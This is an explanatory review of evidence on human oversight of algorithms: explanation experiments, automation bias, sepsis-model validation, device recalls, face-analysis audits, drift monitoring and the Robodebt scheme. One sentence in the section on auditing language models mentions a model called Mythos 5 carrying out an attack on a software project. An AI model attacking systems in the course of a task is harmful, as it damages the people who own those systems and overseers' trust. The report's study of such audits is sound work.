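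The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so anyone who read it could have seen why the predicted price was too high. Yet people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, found a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

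Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning moved their estimates about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's inflated prices, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

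The participants were laypeople with no money at stake. A professional who used the same formula every day might learn its weaknesses. The researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, so an auditor with time to study a model could also benefit from the transparency that distracts a user making a decision.

### Explanations of bad medical advice

The same problem can affect trained professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

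The clinicians assessed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the advice came from an ordinary model, and in the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see explanations based on the X-ray image.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
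|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher | 0.5 to 5.2 higher |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 4.4 points higher | 2.0 to 6.9 higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 7.2 to 15.5 lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower | 4.9 to 13.2 lower |

Explanations reduced the damage from biased advice by an estimated 2.3 points, but the plausible range runs from 2.7 points of added damage to a 7.2-point reduction. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but explanations are very unlikely to undo all the damage.

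This is discouraging because some of the explanations made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the advice.

Bad advice also harmed clinicians' performance more than good advice improved it. If a hospital's clinicians received a mix of the two, without explanations, about four in five cases would need the ordinary model's advice for the clinicians to do as well as they would with no advice. However, the cases were written for a survey, and a doctor on a ward could examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

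Explanations may add little even when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Only about one in six studies in the review had a low risk of bias. In one of these low-risk studies, 118 non-experts found some kinds of explanation more satisfying and trustworthy than others, though a doctor who trusts an explanation can still miss the model's mistake.

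### Language models that argue for their answers

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, even a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

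The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. The rates below at which people accepted wrong answers follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
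|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer were associated with a noticeable fall in the acceptance of wrong answers. That fall was six points, and with fewer than 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance.

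Palod and colleagues found that "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts their conclusion that explanations increased false trust. The experiment is better evidence that one-sided explanations are persuasive than that they leave people worse off overall. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

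### What oversight rules assume

If explanations do so little to help people find mistakes, rules requiring human oversight need some other way to be effective. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) looks for one in 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but Green identified three conditions they shared and compared each with the research.

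| What the rules assume | What Green found in the research |
|---|---|
| People who can overrule an algorithm will correct its mistakes | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| People who understand an algorithm will oversee it better | Explanations don't improve the use of advice, and can increase trust in wrong advice |
| People will consider all the relevant information | People still defer to a machine after training and instructions to check it |

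Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, since an agency can comply by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

Green concludes that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms while frontline staff take the blame. This is mostly convincing, but staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania did overrule many of their algorithm's errors. It is also hard to tell when an override is a mistake. US judges often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing, and Green counts this as harmful. But the algorithms leave out some things that judges have to consider, so a few of these decisions may have been sound.

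Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. No trial has tested this proposal, but it would at least require agencies to collect some of the missing evidence.

### Automation bias

People who rely too much on a machine may fail to act because it gave no alert, or may follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it.

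Suppose the hospital network's model makes 1,000 recommendations, 80 of them wrong, and a nurse accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. The nurse rejects only 8 of the wrong recommendations and accepts the other 72, so the review stops at most a tenth of the errors.

The nurse also rejects 92 of the 920 right recommendations. If the nurse's own decisions are correct three-quarters of the time, rejecting those 92 adds 23 errors, while rejecting the 8 wrong recommendations corrects only 6. The total rises from 80 errors to 97, so the patients would be better off without the review.

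A second nurse rejects half of the wrong recommendations and only 23 of the right ones. This nurse disagrees with the model 63 times, compared with 100 for the first, but errors fall to about 56. Telling the first nurse to disagree more often would lead to more errors, because that nurse can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Yet some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a review is a formality.

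Clinicians who review AI recommendations can filter out some of the harmful ones, but may still miss many. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 clinics in Kenya in which a language model made harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records and 48 (42%) did not. A harmful recommendation in a record doesn't mean that the patient came to harm, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

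### Recruiters and bankers as overseers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 Italians and Germans to act as applicants. The applicants did timed sums and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay.

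The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out both, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

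Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance, and they followed the generic model as often as the fair one. The generic model still shifted their choices towards men and Germans.

The published accounts differ on the size of the shift. According to the conference paper, professionals favoured women when working alone but men when they had the generic model. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a longer account by the same researchers, reports in its detailed results a smaller bias towards women overall and a reversal only among male professionals. The fair model removed the bias towards women, but German professionals still favoured Germans.

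Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. Their finding shows that people can ignore much of a machine's advice and still fail to filter out its discrimination. The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour, since those who said they relied heavily on the AI followed it no more often than the others.

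Ignoring the advice seems to have cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic model got back an average of 110 points on a loan of 100, but would have averaged 120 if they had always followed its advice. The true loss was probably smaller, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants and may have predicted those applicants' results unusually well.

The experiment did not test one of the main reasons for having a human overseer, which is that a person may know something the model doesn't, such as an applicant's explanation for a gap in employment. The professionals saw only the facts the researchers had collected for the models. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they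 wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and regular checks on the final decisions, but the experiment tested neither.

### When a person improves on the machine

Oversight is more useful when the overseer is good at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of those without it. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

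When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

One set of experiments used the same design for two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

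This is a problem for oversight rules, since organisations often adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff. But a nurse who makes the patient ranking slightly less accurate on average might still be worth keeping if the nurse catches a rare mistake that would kill someone. Most of these experiments measured average performance, so they are a poor guide to such cases.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. More capable models have therefore not removed this problem. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so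 the agents may have misread some papers.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. A larger gain also doesn't show that people caught more mistakes. In the trial with exam problems, people who saw an argument for the answer made better judgments overall because they accepted many more right answers, even though they also accepted slightly more wrong ones.

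### What helps overseers, and what it costs

A measure that makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject some wrong advice, but they may reject just as much good advice. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced overreliance on a language model without improving people's ability to rely on it appropriately.

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice is one of the more promising measures. It appeared to prevent the harm from the visible formula in the apartment experiments, although the researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly choosing who estimated first. Green also cites studies in which this kind of prompt improved joint decisions. The main drawback is the extra time. A nurse who spends two more minutes on each of 60 patients needs two more hours. People may also stick to their first answer when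 the machine's is better.

The evidence for warnings about unusual cases is stronger, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly chose which participants saw them. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A hospital would need a second program to find unusual patients, and staff might start ignoring its warnings if too many were false alarms. The program also wouldn't reveal a bad proxy label, because the patients overlooked by a model that predicts spending may look ordinary.

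Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, according to Green. In the first apartment experiment, people practised on ten apartments and saw the real price of each, yet many still missed the model's later mistakes. All ten apartments had ordinary layouts, so practice with serious errors might have prepared people better. However, earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, which is why the researchers put the odd apartments last. Trainees who see many failures may therefore reject advice that would have helped them.

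The evidence on showing users a model's uncertainty is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which this helped people identify unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. One reason is that a score of 70% suggests that about three in ten such answers are wrong but doesn't identify which ones, so a user who rejects all ten also discards about seven correct answers.

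A system can also withhold some of its advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which this reduced automation bias, but users lose the benefit of any withheld advice that was correct.

Another option is to give people the parts of the job they do better than AI, instead of asking them to check everything. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate tasks to people and AI in advance. In these three, the combination did better on average than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results, although other differences between the experiments might explain this. The hospital network could let the model rank patients from their records while nurses assess things the records leave out, such as whether a patient can get to a clinic. To divide the work well,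 the network would first have to test the nurses and the model separately on each part.

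## Studies of systems in use: validation, audits and monitoring

The developer's test results may not show how often the model is wrong about the hospital network's own patients, and therefore how much its nurses need to correct. Some researchers therefore study systems that organisations already use. They check whether models perform as promised, whether public criticism leads companies to fix them, and whether anyone notices when they get worse. These studies come closer to measuring harm than most experiments do, but most still measure only a model's predictions.

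### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient is at risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently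 raised false alarms, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing codes are another proxy label. They record what a hospital charged for, which is a poor guide to when a patient became ill, and a warning is useful only if it comes early. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

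Outside tests of the same model at different hospitals produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Another hospital therefore could not have used Epic's figure or Michigan's to predict its own results.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. The timing suggests that outside testing helped improve the product, although Epic may have planned a new version anyway. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

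### What the newer version does for 1,000 patients

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

These high scores don't show how much work the model creates. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The table applies their results to 1,000 patients at the sites with the lowest and highest scores.

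| Of 1,000 patients | University of Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Develop sepsis | 59 | 22 |
| Develop sepsis before the model can give a reliable score | 18 | 4 |
| Develop sepsis after an alert | 25 | 11 |
| Develop sepsis without an alert, despite having a score | 16 | 7 |
| Trigger an alert but don't develop sepsis | 160 | 39 |

At Michigan, staff would have to consider 185 patients to find 25 with sepsis, and would get no useful warning about the other 34 patients who had it. The 18 patients in the second row became ill within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had the result of a standard blood test that the model needs. The researchers left these 18 out, which makes the model appear to detect 60% of cases instead of about 42%.

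The real number of alerts could be much higher, because the table counts each patient once and the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

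A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. It can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. This is a clear practical reason for a hospital to test a model on its own patients.

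The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% setting, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert from the new version went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which could be enough time to help.

Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died. Their accuracy figures may also be too high, because an alert can lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This is less of a concern because they found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version arrived.

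### Device recalls and missing clinical tests

External validation usually happens after release, but regulators could require clinical testing beforehand. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device, and their manufacturers don't have to test them prospectively on patients. Only three of 1,357 AI devices on the market had been tested for whether they improved patient outcomes, according to the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

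In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with US recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, often more than once. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for similar medical devices in general.

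Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if manufacturers recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 8% of those without it. The researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty, and whether the device was cleared before 2020.

This is an association, and the researchers couldn't adjust for everything that affects recalls. For example, they didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware, which can overheat or break however good the software is. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software.

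That difference in hardware alone could make clinical testing appear to reduce recalls. Suppose testing has no effect, and manufacturers recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of the rest. If 60% of untested devices but only 10% of tested devices have hardware, the recall rate will be 8% for untested devices and 3% for tested ones. The 903 devices in the 2026 study had similar recall rates, 7.8% without a clinical study and 2.6% with one.

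The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't. The plausible ranges for these estimates, roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, largely overlap.

The smaller gap may be an underestimate because the researchers also adjusted for problems that users or manufacturers reported after release. If skipping a clinical study leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of skipping the study. The two studies also drew on largely the same list of devices, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation.

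Sales are another source of confounding. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a widely sold device has more users to discover its faults, and a large company may be better at tracking complaints. A harmful device may never be recalled if nobody monitors it.

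Lee and colleagues recommend either requiring prospective tests on patients or issuing clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies more evidence. Their data give little reason to prefer prospective tests to cheaper tests on old records. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls if they had prospective tests, 1.9 if they had tests on old records, and 3.4 if they had no reported validation.

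### Naming companies whose products perform badly

A hospital can ask a supplier to fix a faulty model, but people whose faces a company analyses usually have no such influence. Publishing an outside audit may put pressure on the company. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru of software that classifies faces by sex, found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

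The auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, then named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports new tests from August 2018 of the three companies' programs and those of two companies the first audit had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

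| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies didn't close the gap by making the programs worse for men.

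The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Nobody tested these two companies' programs in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The auditors also picked the named companies partly for their market share, not at random, and large companies may have been about to update their products anyway.

The timing and pattern of the changes are better evidence that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they released their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group whose poor treatment the audit had reported. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men barely changed, but the programs had made so few errors on them that there was little to improve.

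The companies might also have improved more on the test than in real use. The auditors hadn't shared their photographs but had published enough detail for a company to build a similar set. Companies can also choose a way of counting errors that makes their results look better. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 17%. IBM had counted only the predictions its program made with at least 99% confidence.

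A smaller accuracy gap in guessing people's sex doesn't establish that fewer people were harmed, because a company may fix the fault an auditor publicised and leave a more dangerous one in place. Police use face recognition to match a photograph to a person, not to guess someone's sex. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the program.

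The audit still went further than many other measures, because outsiders found a fault, companies changed their products, and outsiders then checked the changes. Publicity was probably essential, but under New York City's hiring law, the employer controls whether the public can find its audit.

### Auditing language models in the same way

Comparing audits from before and after a criticism is harder with language models. Developers replace the models often, so an improvement may have nothing to do with the audit, and published test questions can end up in the training data. When Mythos 5's attack on a software project was replayed with a newer Claude model, the newer model did not repeat it. This comes close to a before-and-after test, but there was no comparison with a company that had not been criticized.

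A better audit could borrow from the face-analysis study and fix its main weakness. Auditors could test the models of ten companies on the same day, publish the results for five chosen at random, and test all ten again six months later with new questions. If the five named companies improved by 12 points on average and the others by 7, publicity would account for about 5 points of the improvement, though some of that difference could be due to chance. The auditors would have to tell the other five companies about any serious danger immediately, which would make the comparison less clear but might protect people.

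### How many hospitals check their models

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the news site Healthcare Dive. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asks hospitals what proportion of their models they have checked, so the figures depend on the cutoff researchers choose. In the 2024 round, 71% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. Including hospitals that checked only a few models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. Some 79% said they monitored at least some models after launch.

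These figures show self-reported adoption. One person answered for each hospital, and in 2024 about a fifth of these respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. A hospital that ran a thorough test could give the same answer as one that only glanced at a supplier's chart. The survey doesn't show whether any hospital changed or withdrew a model because of what it found.

Richer hospitals and those that belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test their models. Patients at a small independent hospital may therefore get a model that nobody has tested on people like them. This pattern also confounds any simple comparison of patients' health between hospitals that test their models and hospitals that don't.

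The checks may also be falling behind the technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was to write notes from a recording of a patient's visit. The earlier questions about testing covered only predictive models, which give a score that a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. Checking a written note for a missing symptom takes a person much longer than checking a score.

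### Models that get worse after release

A model can pass a local test and later become unreliable. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* describes data drift, in which a model performs badly because its current data no longer resemble the data it learned from. This can happen when patients, working habits or laboratory tests change. According to the 2026 review by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally produced more false positives over time, and its flags became less likely to be right.

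Alerts can become less useful even if the model distinguishes patients with and without a condition as well as before. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis at Michigan halved. For every 1,000 patients it scored, the model would still raise more than 160 false alerts, but only about 12 true ones. The share of correct alerts would fall from 13% to 7%, and staff might start ignoring them.

Detecting drift by continuing to measure accuracy can be slow. If the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan fell from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 190 cases to have a good chance of distinguishing the fall from random variation. To see that many cases, it would have to follow more than 4,600 patients, which a small hospital might take a year or more to admit.

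Another option is to monitor the incoming data for changes, without waiting to see who becomes ill. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested this on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The system detected shifts in patients' characteristics, where patients came from, and important laboratory tests. Retraining the model whenever the system detected drift significantly improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

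This is good evidence that monitoring can help if it leads to retraining, since a warning alone would not have improved the predictions. Not every change in the data makes a model worse, so this kind of monitoring can also raise false alarms. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on medical images and found that results depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics. It also found that a model's accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed.

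A model is especially hard to monitor when acting on its predictions prevents the outcomes it predicts. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert by treating an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital will record a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records may cause it to rate similar patients as low risk. One solution is to hide the alerts for a small random share of patients, but doctors may reasonably refuse because sepsis can be fatal.

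None of these monitoring studies compared patient outcomes at hospitals that monitored their models with those at hospitals that didn't. The Toronto researchers compared only predictions.

### Which links to patient harm researchers have observed

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the path from a faulty model to an injured patient into five stages. A flaw in the data or design affects what the model recommends, staff accept or reject the recommendation, the patient's care changes, and the patient is harmed. The table lists the most direct evidence that each stage leads to the next, and for the claim that safeguards interrupt this sequence.

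| Link | Most direct evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw leads to bad output | Ranking patients by cost overlooked illness in Black patients | Other models may have other flaws |
| Staff accept bad output | In Kenya, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations appeared in final records | A record doesn't show what the patient went on to do |
| Care changes | Studies of systems in use found delays, workarounds and extra work | Other changes at the same hospital may contribute |
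| Patients come to harm | 16% of 266 US reports about problems with devices that use machine learning described actual harm | Nobody knows how many patients the devices served |
| Safeguards reduce harm | Little direct evidence | Most studies stop at predictions or decisions |

The 266 reports show that people were harmed in incidents involving these devices, but not how often. The devices would look dangerous if the roughly 43 reports of harm came from 10,000 patients, but might be safer than the alternative if they came from 100 million. The reports also seldom distinguish an error by the AI from a broken machine or a user's mistake.

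The Kenyan study shows why researchers should count benefits as well as harms. The process fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations, about as many as had harmful advice. A hospital that counted only the harmful advice might withdraw a system that did about as much good as harm. In the later trial, investigators attributed no serious harm to the system.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose studies to illustrate their argument and did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed relevant evidence. They propose safeguards at each stage, including local testing and clear rules for withdrawing a model, but acknowledge that nobody has validated the full set. They also cite a review of 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care, which found that many had limited use in practice.

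### How far the medical evidence carries

Most of this research is in medicine, partly because hospitals record what happens to patients, often within hours of a prediction. Regulators also publish lists of devices and recalls, many hospitals use the same commercial model, and doctors have a long tradition of testing treatments.

Other fields often lack the outcomes that a similar study would need. If a bank approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants and 30 default, it can calculate a 5% error rate among its approvals, but it can't tell how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. Unfair treatment is most likely among those refusals. Employers have the same problem with candidates they reject. Testing a model locally is still worthwhile in these fields, but it can miss the people the model harmed.

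The finding most likely to apply outside hospitals is that a model's performance in one place is a poor guide to its performance in another, because the causes, such as different populations, thresholds and ways of recording outcomes, aren't specific to hospitals. The size of the effect will probably differ, and the sepsis studies can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a bank's model will lose in a new city.

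Local tests are harder to define for general-purpose models. A sepsis model has one task, whereas a chatbot may draft a letter, explain a contract and advise on a rash. An organisation can test the uses it knows about, but its staff and customers will find others. Evidence is thin even in medicine. Of the 4,609 clinical studies of language models counted in one 2026 review, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

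## Case reports of harm and of harm averted

An inquiry into a single failure can trace a fault to the people it hurt, which studies of many systems rarely do. Investigators can read a team's emails, question officials under oath, and find out which warnings people received before they went ahead. Companies also publish accounts of their own failures, though they choose what to include.

### Robodebt

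From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had received in error. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The scheme compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that welfare recipients had declared. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy online, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based payments on what a person earned in each fortnight.

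Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. Averaging over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the student appears to have been overpaid A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The scheme would demand A$650 plus a 10% penalty, even though the student owed nothing.

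The main fault was in the rule, because a clerk applying it by hand would have reached the same wrong answer. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that relied on the same employer figures when people didn't respond. Separately, the software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

Automation mattered mostly because it removed checks and increased scale. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, their employers. From September 2016 the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with online. The commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights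 automation risk*.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It later agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

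Most of the measures that guidance recommends were either missing or failed.

| Measure | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Ineffective | Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| Pilot | Ineffective | Only about 40% of people made contact, and nobody properly evaluated the results before the launch |
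| Outside consultation | Missing | Officials consulted no groups with an interest in welfare |
| User testing | Missing | The department scheduled it for 2017, after the launch |
| Review by staff | Mostly removed | The system issued debts that nobody had checked |
| Outside oversight | Ineffective | Two departments misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government |
| Appeals to a tribunal | Ineffective beyond single cases | Tribunal members cancelled debts, but the department ignored the wider implications |
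| Court action | Effective, but late | Two cases in 2019 led the government to stop raising debts from averages alone |

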